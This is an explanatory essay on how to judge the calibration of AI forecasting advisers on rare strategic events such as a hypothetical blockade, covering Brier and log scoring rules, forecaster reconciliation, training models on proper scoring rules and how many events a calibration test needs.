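# Judging the calibration of AI advisers on rare, one-off strategic events

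## What calibration means and why one event cannot settle it

Governments have long asked their analysts how likely a war, a coup or a blockade is, and some now ask AI systems too. An AI adviser is an AI system whose probabilities or recommendations inform a human decision. Many of the questions put to AI advisers concern one-off strategic events, meaning consequential events with few or no close repeats, such as an invasion or the fall of a regime. In a hypothetical case, an AI adviser gives a 2% chance that a state will blockade an island within 90 days, and a rival forecast (a second recorded probability for the same event) gives 20%. If the blockade happens, it is hard to tell from that outcome alone whether the adviser was badly calibrated or unlucky.

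The case is close to current practice. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) pointed to two early examples: the company Rhombus Power, whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, a US military system that forecast Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Debora Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, describes language models doing work that only human analysts used to do. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested leading models on 42 checkable questions set at 11 moments in the opening days of the 2026 Middle East war, giving them only the news available at each moment. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics among many actors. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models choose and justify actions in crisis exercises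 originally built to train people. On general forecasting questions, the best AI systems now score 68.8 on the ForecastBench index, against 68.9 for "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. However, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, warns that the people and the machines answered different sets of questions.

### A property of many forecasts

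Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events given those probabilities happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to measure it. An evaluator groups all the questions on which the forecaster gave a probability close to some value, say 2%, counts how many came out "yes", and does the same for other values. The forecaster is well calibrated if the share of "yes" answers in each group, or bin, is close to the bin's probability. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 500 events a probability near 2%, about ten of them should happen.

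The blockade forecast is the only one in its bin, so the share of events that happen in that bin must be either 0% or 100%. Every forecast between those values misses, whichever way things turn out, which makes the comparison meaningless. The blockade also doesn't contradict the 2% forecast, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. One outcome can refute outright only a forecast of 0%, if the event happens, or of 100%, if it does not. Nor does the blockade show that the rival forecaster, who gave 20%, is well calibrated, since an event with a 20% chance should not happen four times in five. The blockade is evidence for 20% over 2%, because it was ten times as probable on the rival's figure, but this does not measure how well either forecaster is calibrated.

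Putting a margin of error around the single case does not help. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) criticises an attempt to do so by Hart, Michie and Cooke, who were writing about forecasts of violent behaviour. In their illustration, a player draws a card and wins unless it is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75% on every draw. They expect the share of wins to fall between 74% and 76% over 10,000 draws, and between 66% and 82% over 100 draws. They then apply the same formula to one draw and get a range from 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that one draw can only yield a win rate of 0% or 100%, so the range describes nothing.

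Dawid also gives a strategic example. Three days after announcing the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama said it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was in the compound. Bin Laden was there, and Dawid asks whether that outcome justified the 55% in any sense. It did not show that the 55% was well calibrated, because the outcome would have been just as compatible with a forecast of 45% or 95%.

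### Good calibration without useful forecasts

Even over a long run, calibration is less of an achievement than it sounds. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, one per cardinal, each asking whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has a single bin with one "yes" in a hundred. That is perfect calibration, and anyone could achieve it without knowing a single cardinal's name. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, the eventual pope among them, and about 0.5% to each of the remaining 95. Her 10% bin contains one success out of five, which is 20%, and her 0.5% bin contains none. On paper she is the worse calibrated of the two, yet hers is the forecast that a foreign ministry would pay for. (Her apparent error also rests on one conclave. Over many conclaves her 10% might prove exactly right.)

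She has discrimination, which the other forecaster lacks. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The flat 1% reflects only the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. An AI adviser could treat blockades in the same way. If one tense dispute in fifty led to a blockade, an adviser that gave 2% to every dispute would look excellent on a calibration chart but would never warn anyone of a blockade. The 2% in the running case might be a number of that sort, or it might come from close attention to where the ships were, and the figure alone does not show which.

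Stricter tests can detect the lazy forecaster. Dawid considers a climate in which it rains on alternate days and a forecaster who always gives 50%. The forecasts match the overall frequency of rain and also pass the bin test. But on the odd-numbered days alone, the average forecast is still 50% while it rains every time. In the most demanding version, the examiner may select any subset of days using the information the forecaster had at the time (Tuesdays after two wet days, for instance), and the average forecast must match the frequency of rain in that subset. Dawid proved that two forecasters who work from the same information and pass every such test must eventually give practically the same probabilities.

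This comes close to implying that correct probabilities exist and that we can find them from data. But the agreement holds only in the limit of an infinite series, and we can generally change any finite number of forecasts in that series without making the record fail. The forecast for the blockade could be 2%, 20% or 70%, and the infinite record would still pass.

### The single-case problem

Comparing the two forecasts with the true probability of this blockade would require an estimate of that probability, which usually comes from a base rate. A base rate requires a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to use in calculating it. The blockade belongs to several such classes at once, including every pair of hostile neighbours in every 90-day period since 1945, disputes over islands, and crises in which one side had already put its fleet to sea.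 The class of all hostile neighbours would probably give a tiny figure drawn from thousands of observations, while the class of naval mobilisations might give a large figure drawn from a handful.

Adding detail does not remove the need to choose a reference class. In Dawid's example, an insurer wants to know the risk that Sam will die within 12 months. The insurer can match him with people of his age and sex, then with those who also share his smoking and drinking habits, and so on. Each added detail shrinks the class until only Sam is left, and the death rate may not settle on a stable value along the way. Two sensible classes can also conflict. To estimate the risk that a student called Karl will fail his statistics exam, one could use his failure rate in other exams or other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are defensible, and they will usually differ.

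In a footnote, Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist, so he rejects them as a standard for judging his forecasts. He still sees value in a probability for one event, which he reads as the odds at which the forecaster would bet, given everything the forecaster knows. Others can test many of that forecaster's probabilities together, and passing that test justifies what Dawid calls "limited confidence" in the single case. Any trust the 2% deserved before the blockade therefore had to come from the adviser's record on other questions. But the more a forecaster relies on details peculiar to the case, the harder the forecasts are to test against anything else.

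Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, also hold that nobody can know the probability of an unrepeated event. They compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the beginning of time, so each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. No amount of rainfall data could tell the two worlds apart. They show that these unknowable probabilities can still be contested. Two parties who accept the same data cannot keep disagreeing widely, because the disagreement itself shows them where to look for an error.

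### How two forecasters can correct each other

The argument needs two models, each of which gives a probability for every case in some large population, such as every tense dispute in every quarter. It also needs two settings. A gap ε fixes how far apart two probabilities must be to count as a disagreement, and a share α fixes how many cases the models must disagree on before anyone worries. The procedure, in slightly simplified form, is this:

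1. Collect the cases on which the models differ by more than ε and sort them into two piles, according to which model gave the higher probability. If these cases make up a share α of the population, at least one pile holds a share of α/2 or more.
2. Take that pile. Every difference in it points the same way, so the models' average forecasts for the pile are also more than ε apart.
3. Count how often the event happened in the pile. A single frequency cannot lie within ε/2 of two averages that are more than ε apart. At least one model is therefore wrong by ε/2 or more, and the data have falsified it.
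4. Shift all of that model's forecasts in the pile by the amount of its error. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) falls by the pile's share of the population times the square of the error. That is at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8.
5. Start again with the corrected model, and stop when the models disagree on less than a share α of the cases.

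The loop must end because each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and no Brier score can fall below zero. Roth and colleagues prove that, allowing for some rounding, the loop makes at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' starting Brier scores. Both models finish at least as accurate as they began, and any model that was corrected finishes more accurate than it began.

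For example, suppose the adviser and its rival had each forecast 1,000 disputes, agreeing closely on 800 of them, while the adviser gave 2% and the rival 20% to each of the other 200. Blockades follow in 30 of those 200, or 15%, so the adviser was 13 points too low and the rival 5 points too high. The procedure corrects the larger error first and raises the adviser's 200 forecasts to 15%, which lowers its Brier score over the whole set by 0.2 × 0.13², or about 0.0034. The two forecasts are now 5 points apart, which counts as agreement if ε, the tolerance for disagreement, is 10 points. Both sides have learnt that 2% was too low for disputes of that description, and a charge of bad calibration can hardly be firmer than that, but they still don't know the true chance of a blockade in any one dispute.

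Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Sandroni about tests of a single forecaster. If someone who knew the true probabilities would be sure to pass such a test, then some forecasting method without that knowledge can pass it too, whatever the outcomes. Tests that compare two forecasters can avoid this problem, because a forecaster who gives 2% and one who gives 20% to the same long list of cases cannot both be right.

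Strategic affairs rarely supply a long list of shared cases. Both sides must accept the same data, the cases must be independent draws from the population that the forecasts concern, and neither model may have trained on them. The number of cases needed for the guarantee grows roughly as log(1/δ)/(α³ε²), where δ is the chance of failure the parties will tolerate. With α and ε both at 0.1, the factor 1/(α³ε²) alone is 100,000. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small, which is true for a life insurer. It is also a worst-case figure, and far fewer cases are enough to detect a single wide gap. But Balakrishnan and colleagues name the rarity of geopolitical events, together with patchy and inconsistent records of them, as one of the two main obstacles to predicting them with AI. The available cases are seldom independent, because one war helps to cause the next, and a language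 model has probably been trained on accounts of how the famous ones ended.

The rival must also be a model, or at least a forecaster willing to answer many questions. The procedure doesn't work on an expert who gives only one forecast, such as 20% for one island. An AI adviser is easier to contest in this respect than most human advisers, because it can produce a thousand forecasts in an afternoon.

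Two models can be successfully reconciled overall and still disagree on the case that matters. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom this happens. Reconciliation guarantees only that such people are few, so an institution can give them extra time or a panel of experts. An unprecedented blockade looks like the same kind of case. A panel of experts would review it anyway, and they would face the same conflicting estimates of 2% and 20%.

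### Forecasts and recommendations

Advisers also recommend actions, and a recommendation can fail without being a mistake. C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, makes this point about military systems such as the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, which uses AI to analyse battlefield data and may increasingly propose decisions. Officers can, at least in principle, check whether a machine has identified an enemy vehicle correctly. They can't check a plan in the same way, because a plan that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation.

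A recent military scare is the same kind of case as the vehicles. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that US forces had prepared to act on a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says an analyst had produced the report with a language model. The claim concerned cargo already on board and involved no probability, so one ship was enough to prove it false.

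In the blockade case, the two kinds of output differ once costs are included. Suppose that sending a fleet early costs 1 unit and would prevent 30 units of damage if the blockade came. Sending it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a blockade exceeds one in thirty, about 3.3%. At 2% the expected saving is only 0.6 units, so the ships should stay in port. At 20% it is 6 units, so they should sail. If the evidence at the time really supported 2%, keeping the ships in port was the better choice, even though the blockade came. A poor forecast can also lead to the right decision. An adviser that gave 5% when its evidence supported 20% would still have sent the fleet, and probably nobody would have investigated the error.

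## Scoring one forecast against one outcome

One blockade cannot show whether an adviser is well calibrated, but a scoring rule can measure how much better one forecast of it did than another. The rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. The two in common use are the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, and the log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. Both always rank two forecasts of a single event in the same order, but the margin between the forecasts can differ widely depending on the rule, especially when the probabilities are small, as they usually are for wars and blockades.

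### The Brier score and honest reporting

For one event the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the blockade happens, the adviser's 2% scores 0.98², or 0.9604, and the rival's 20% scores 0.8², or 0.64. If there is no blockade within the 90 days, the adviser scores 0.0004 and the rival 0.04.

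A score is of little use if forecasters can improve it by misreporting what they believe. The Brier score gives them no such opening, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has a chance p and reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

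The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no report can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief, so misreporting worsens the expected score by the square of the gap between them. A forecaster who believes 20% expects to score 0.16 by reporting it and 0.1924 by reporting 2%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when honest reporting gives the best expected score. The proof holds whether p is a real chance in the world or only a degree of belief, so someone who agrees with Dawid that a single blockade has no true probability can still accept it.

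Some natural-looking rules fail this test, such as scoring a forecast by its distance from the outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believes an event is 20% likely expects a distance of 0.32 if they report 20%, but only 0.2 if they report 0%. Training an adviser on that rule would teach it to answer 0% for everything it considers less likely than not, including a blockade it believes has a 20% chance of happening.

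Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster wants a good score on average, and many forecasters want to win. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 who gives even odds on the next US presidential election, picks one winner anyway, and answers every question about the politics of 2025 on that assumption. If the pick is wrong, the whole set of answers fails, but half the time it is right, and the forecaster may well top the benchmark, ahead of everyone who hedged. A contest over one blockade can reward a forecaster for understating the risk. Suppose the rival forecaster sincerely believes the chance of a blockade is 20% but earns a reward only for outscoring the adviser's 2%. By the rival's own estimate, reporting a number above 2% has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the blockade happens, while reporting a number below 2% has an 80%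 chance. The rival should therefore report something like 1%, and the government won't learn that the rival believes the risk is 20%.

### The log score and the likelihood ratio

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. The units are called nats. This rule is proper too. The expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), rises as q approaches p from either side and peaks where they meet. The average cost of reporting q instead of p is

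p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The running case then looks like this:

| | Blockade | No blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser (2%), Brier score | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| Rival (20%), Brier score | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Adviser (2%), log score | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| Rival (20%), log score | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 to 1 for the rival | 1.225 to 1 for the adviser |

The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecast gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave it. If the blockade comes, that is 0.20/0.02, or 10. The difference between the two log scores is 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, because subtracting the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their ratio. A gap in log scores therefore has a direct meaning as evidence, unlike a gap in Brier scores. If the two forecasts had been 0.1% and 1%, the likelihood ratio would still have been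 10, but the gap in Brier scores would have shrunk from 0.32 to 0.018.

Both forecasters expected a quiet 90 days, so that outcome favours the adviser by a factor of only 0.98/0.80. Offsetting one blockade would take about eleven quiet periods in separate, comparable disputes, so a serious test has to accumulate evidence over many events.

### From a ratio to a verdict

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the rival forecast after the event equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 to 1 therefore makes the rival ten times as likely to be right only if the two forecasts were equally credible beforehand.

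Suppose that a minister who knew the adviser's good record had thought there was only a 10% chance that the rival had the better model of such disputes. These prior odds are 1 to 9. The blockade multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 9, which raises the probability that the rival has the better model to 10/19, or about 53%. The minister is now close to undecided, even though newspapers would treat the outcome as a disgrace for the adviser. The same evidence should move a colleague who had started at 50% to 91%, and one who had started at 1% to 9%. Had the 90 days passed quietly, the first minister would have moved only from 10% to 8.3%.

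The same arithmetic is useful before the event. A minister who gives 90% credence to the adviser's 2% model and 10% to the rival 20% model should put the chance of a blockade at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. Under the earlier assumption that a fleet costs 1 unit and would prevent 30 units of damage, the minister should send it if the chance of a blockade is above 3.3%, so 10% credence in the rival model is enough to justify sending it. A minister who kept the fleet in port therefore cannot justify that decision by the adviser's 2% alone, and must also have thought that the rival model had very little chance of being right.

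The calculation assumes that one of the two models is right, which favors both of them. A third forecaster who had given 60% would beat the adviser by 30 to 1 and the rival by 3 to 1. When a single event happens, the forecaster who gave it the highest probability always scores best, however foolish the reasoning. Because nobody can give more than 100%, the ratio against a forecast of 2% can never exceed 50 to 1 on one outcome.

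### What happens at small probabilities

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and the adviser reports 0.1%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. Yet the expected penalty in Brier score is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Over a thousand such forecasts, the penalties would add up to about 0.08, less than the 0.25 penalty for a single forecast of 50%. The expected penalty is the same for an error nobody would worry about, such as reporting 50.9% when the true chance is 50%.

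The expected penalty in log score is about 0.014 nats, nearly 90 times the penalty for reporting 50.9% instead of 50%. The log score depends on the ratio between the probabilities, while the Brier score depends on the difference between them. For rare disasters the ratio usually matters more, since a risk ten times as large justifies roughly ten times the spending.

The Brier score also penalizes tenfold errors unequally. When the true risk is 1%, reporting 10% adds an average penalty of 0.0081, a hundred times the penalty for reporting 0.1%. Under the log score, the overestimate adds 0.071 nats, only five times as much as the underestimate. Neither rule accounts for the relative harm of a missed blockade and a false alarm, but an adviser tuned on Brier scores has a stronger incentive to understate small risks than one tuned on log scores. Paleka and colleagues make the related criticism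 that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial AI forecasters for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. If no treaty comes, the outcome will favour FutureSearch by 0.99/0.978, or about 1.01 to 1, which is practically nothing. Even a signed treaty would favour Preseen by only 2.2 to 1. Yet a donor deciding whether to fund a campaign for such a treaty might care a good deal about which number is right.

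### The case against the log score

Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. This penalty is defensible, since 0% means "impossible" and the event happened. But a language model may output 0% just by rounding down a small probability, and a rule that discards a thousand good forecasts because of one such slip is of little use for choosing between systems.

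The usual way to keep the log score finite is to limit how extreme a probability can be. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) raised every probability below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered every one above 99.9% to 99.9%, so the worst possible log score was about −6.9. With these limits, forecasts of 0.1% and one in a million get the same score, but the scores for forecasts of 2% and 20% don't change.

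Wrongly settled questions are a more serious problem. Imagine that a navy starts stopping and searching ships bound for the island, and the official who settles the question calls this a blockade when the agreed definition did not cover it. A forecaster who had given 0.1% loses 6.9 nats, as much as ten forecasts of 50% would cost. Without a floor, a forecast of one in a million would lose 13.8 nats, or twenty times the cost of a 50% forecast. The Brier score caps the damage at 1, the cost of four such forecasts. Mistakes of this kind also distort the incentive. If one settlement in 200 is wrong, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will go into the record as a "yes" about 0.6% of the time. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.6%, which is mostly a forecast of the official's mistakes. (The Brier score has the same flaw in principle, but the sums at stake are so small that it hardly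 matters.)

The log score still seems the better choice for comparing two forecasts of a rare event because it is sensitive to small probabilities, provided that someone fixes the floor and the settlement criteria in advance. Clear questions reduce the harm from its drawbacks.

### Training a model on different scores

Developers can also use these scores as rewards when training a forecasting model. In theory, every proper rule should push the model towards the same honest probabilities. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained five copies of an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions drawn from news events, changing only the scoring rule between copies. Each copy answered every question eight times, and the training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The five rules were the log score,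 the Brier score, the spherical score (another standard proper rule) and two rules from the "beta" family, one giving most weight to errors at low probabilities and the other to errors near 50%.

They then tested the copies on 965 questions held back from training, about 28.5% of which came out "yes". A forecaster who gave 28.5% to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the copies trained on the log and Brier scores both reached about 0.165. Calibration varied more. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between the forecasts and how often the answer was "yes", giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. The gap was 11 percentage points for the untrained model, 5.7 for the Brier-trained copy and 4.3 for the log-trained one. The copy trained on the rule that concentrates near 50% hardly improved, with a gap of 9.5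 points.

In that first comparison, the log-trained copy had the best log score of the five, and the Brier-trained copy narrowly had the best Brier score. In a repeat of the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log-trained copies had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained copies. The log-trained copies also had a smaller calibration gap, 4.3 points against 6.6, while the two groups were equally good at ranking events that happened above events that did not.

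The Brier-trained and log-trained copies differed more durably in the kind of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that splits forecasting error into three parts. They estimated that the Brier-trained copies used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained copies had less systematic bias and less random scatter. They suggest that low scatter may matter most when people act directly on individual forecasts. A government facing a single blockade is in that position, although it can also ask the model many times and average the answers.

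These results do not settle which rule should train an adviser on strategic warning. The experiment used one model and one set of questions, and more than a quarter of the test events happened, so they were not rare. With ten bins of equal width, forecasts of 0.1%, 2% and 9% would all fall in the lowest bin, so a good calibration figure is little evidence that the model can tell a remote risk from a serious one. The 0.1% floor also weakened the log score for forecasts near zero, where it differs most from the other scores. The experiment does show that two rules with the same theoretical guarantee can produce models that err in different ways, so a buyer should ask which score a vendor trained on.

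### A 5% forecast that came true

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve another by the end of the year.

AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-produced proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which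 he had developed with Anthropic's AI in about six weeks. The second proof doesn't change the score, because the forecast was about whether AI would solve at least one problem.

Whether the question came out "yes" depends on its wording. Alexander paraphrases it in a few words without giving its settlement criteria, and other questions on the same subject have criteria that would reverse the answer. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof would probably fail the first condition, because Alpöge supplied the initial strategy. The Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to meet it. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026),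 about 10,000 AI agents worked on that proof for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. However, Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a large panel of experts and superforecasters, asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. This wording allows more human contribution but sets a much stricter standard of proof. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute must recognise the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the forecaster, gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. His 2% mainly reflected this waiting period,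 and it will almost certainly score well.

Suppose the summer question had borrowed each of these sets of criteria, and that a hypothetical rival had given 25% where the leading forecasters gave 5%:

| What a "yes" requires | Result for 2026 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem, in the ordinary sense | Yes, on 8 September | 5 to 1 for the 25% forecast |
| AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof | No, unless a journal publishes by 31 December | 1.27 to 1 for the 5% forecast, if no |
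| The Clay Institute recognises a solution with substantial AI help | No | 1.27 to 1 for the 5% forecast |

The ordinary sense fits Alexander's wording best, and he counts the forecast as a failure. On that reading, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025 and the 25% forecast has a score of 0.5625. Someone who had given the rival a 10% chance of having the better view of AI progress should raise that to about 36%. That is a real shift, but it is well short of showing that the leading forecasters were badly calibrated, because one in twenty of a well-calibrated forecaster's 5% forecasts should come true. It doesn't matter that several of them gave the same figure, since they were all forecasting one event. Alexander's broader complaint, that top forecasters underestimate AI progress every year, is much more damaging if true, because it concerns many events.

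A forecaster can also judge himself too harshly because of a question's fine print. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls his 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 "woefully off". He had joined FRI's panel in August 2025. If the 7% was his answer to the panel's question, the question will resolve as "no" under the two-year rule, and a forecast he regards as one of his worst will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.0049.

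A forecaster who had been certain that AI would succeed in 2026 would get a perfect score on both rules and beat the 5% forecast by 20 to 1, the most that any rival could achieve against it. But there are always many confident people predicting different things. If twenty of them are each certain of a different event, and each event has a 5% chance, on average one will be right and will beat the well-calibrated forecaster by 20 to 1. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's advance in mathematics. That alone is not a reason to trust Schmidt's judgement over the superforecasters'. The ratio is fair evidence only if an observer picked out the forecaster before the result was known. Even then, an observer who had given such certainty a 1% chance of being justified should raise that chance only to about 17%. Had the year ended without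 a proof, the same forecaster would have had a log score of minus infinity.

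## How many events a calibration test needs

One blockade favours the rival's 20% forecast over the adviser's 2% by 10 to 1, which leaves a minister who had trusted the adviser close to undecided. A record of many forecasts would provide more evidence. The number of forecasts needed depends on the size of the error the examiner hopes to catch, and it grows quickly if the outcomes are not independent, meaning that one helps to predict another.

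### The expected evidence per event

Suppose an adviser assigns probability q to each of a series of events whose true probability is p. Each outcome adds a log likelihood ratio to the evidence against the adviser. This ratio is ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not. On average, one event adds p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is the expression given earlier for the expected loss from misreporting under the log score.

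If the true chance of a blockade is 20% and the adviser says 2%, a blockade adds 2.30 nats and a quiet period takes away 0.20. Blockades come a fifth of the time, so the average gain is about 0.30 nats per dispute. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so about ten disputes should be enough. Smaller errors and rarer events take much longer:

| Stated probability | True chance | Evidence per event | Events needed for 20 to 1 | Hits expected among them |
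|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.298 nats | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.041 nats | 73 | 4 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.016 nats | 184 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 nats | 213 | 2 |

A tenfold underestimate becomes clear after the event has occurred about twice, whether the true risk is 20% or 1%. At 1%, though, the examiner needs about 200 cases, nearly all without the event, to see it occur twice.

These are averages, and by chance a test may need more disputes. If the true risk is 20%, there is a 38% chance that ten disputes will produce at most one blockade, leaving the odds against the adviser below 2 to 1. With 21 disputes, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is 82%. It takes longer to confirm that an adviser is well calibrated than to detect a badly calibrated one. If 2% is right, each dispute adds only 0.15 nats of evidence for it on average, so it takes about 20 disputes to reach odds of 20 to 1 against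 the rival estimate of 20%.

The comparison can also favour a poorly calibrated adviser. Suppose the true risk is 5%. The adviser's 2% is less than half the true risk, but the rival's 20% is further off, so each dispute moves the evidence towards the adviser by 0.08 nats on average. The evidence will favour the adviser on average whenever the true risk is below about 8%. A long record of beating one alarmist rival is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is well calibrated.

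### Counting the hits

An examiner without a rival forecast can count how many of the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated adviser gives 2% to each of 100 independent events, about two should happen. The examiner decides in advance how many would be too many to plausibly blame on luck. There is a 5.1% chance that five or more will happen and a 1.5% chance that six or more will. Statisticians usually want false alarms no more than 5% of the time, so the cut-off has to be six.

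If the true rate is 20%, this test is almost certain to detect the error. If the true rate is 5%, it detects the error only 38% of the time, so an adviser that understates every risk by a factor of 2.5 is more likely to pass than fail. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real error, and the usual target is 80%. Doubling the record to 200 forecasts, with a cut-off of eight hits, raises the power to 79%.

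Counting hits is a much weaker test for an adviser that exaggerates. The strongest evidence of exaggeration is no hits at all, but a perfectly calibrated adviser that made 100 forecasts of 2% would still have a 13% chance of that result. The chance falls below 5% only at 149 forecasts, so a ministry that suspects its adviser's 2% forecasts are too high will wait a long time to confirm it.

### Closely matched forecasters

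US presidential elections show how slowly a track record grows when events are scarce. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) asked how many elections it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than a pundit who flips a coin. They generously assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit's guesses are unrelated to the forecaster's, and that each election is independent of the others.

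A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as the website FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. After one election, this forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

They also compared stated probabilities, assuming that the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and that a perfect forecaster always says 89%. That forecaster would need 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against someone who always says 85%. The formula for expected evidence gives a similar order of magnitude for the 85% comparison. Each election adds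 about 0.007 nats on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 440 elections, or 1,760 years.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on election forecasts for *The Economist*, thinks the study overstates how long a test would take. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* he points out that forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and that a coin flip would have been a ridiculous forecast for the lopsided elections of 1984 and 1996. Scoring only wins and losses ignores the margin. The researchers replied that a forecaster with 85% accuracy who had started in 1980 would still not have been distinguishable from a coin-flipper until 2028. But Gelman agrees with them that the record cannot show which of two reasonable forecasts is better.

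His objection suggests a way to learn more from each dispute. A blockade has no vote margin, but an examiner could also ask the adviser to predict a number, such as how many ships the navy will turn back. The 2,588 years is the time needed to distinguish 89% from 85%, a difference that would rarely change a government's decision. The difference between 2% and 20% would change it, and is far easier to detect.

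*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that an AI system beats a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. It assumes that half the events happen and that the system's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of α in average Brier score, a test then needs about 0.139/α² questions. An advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many.

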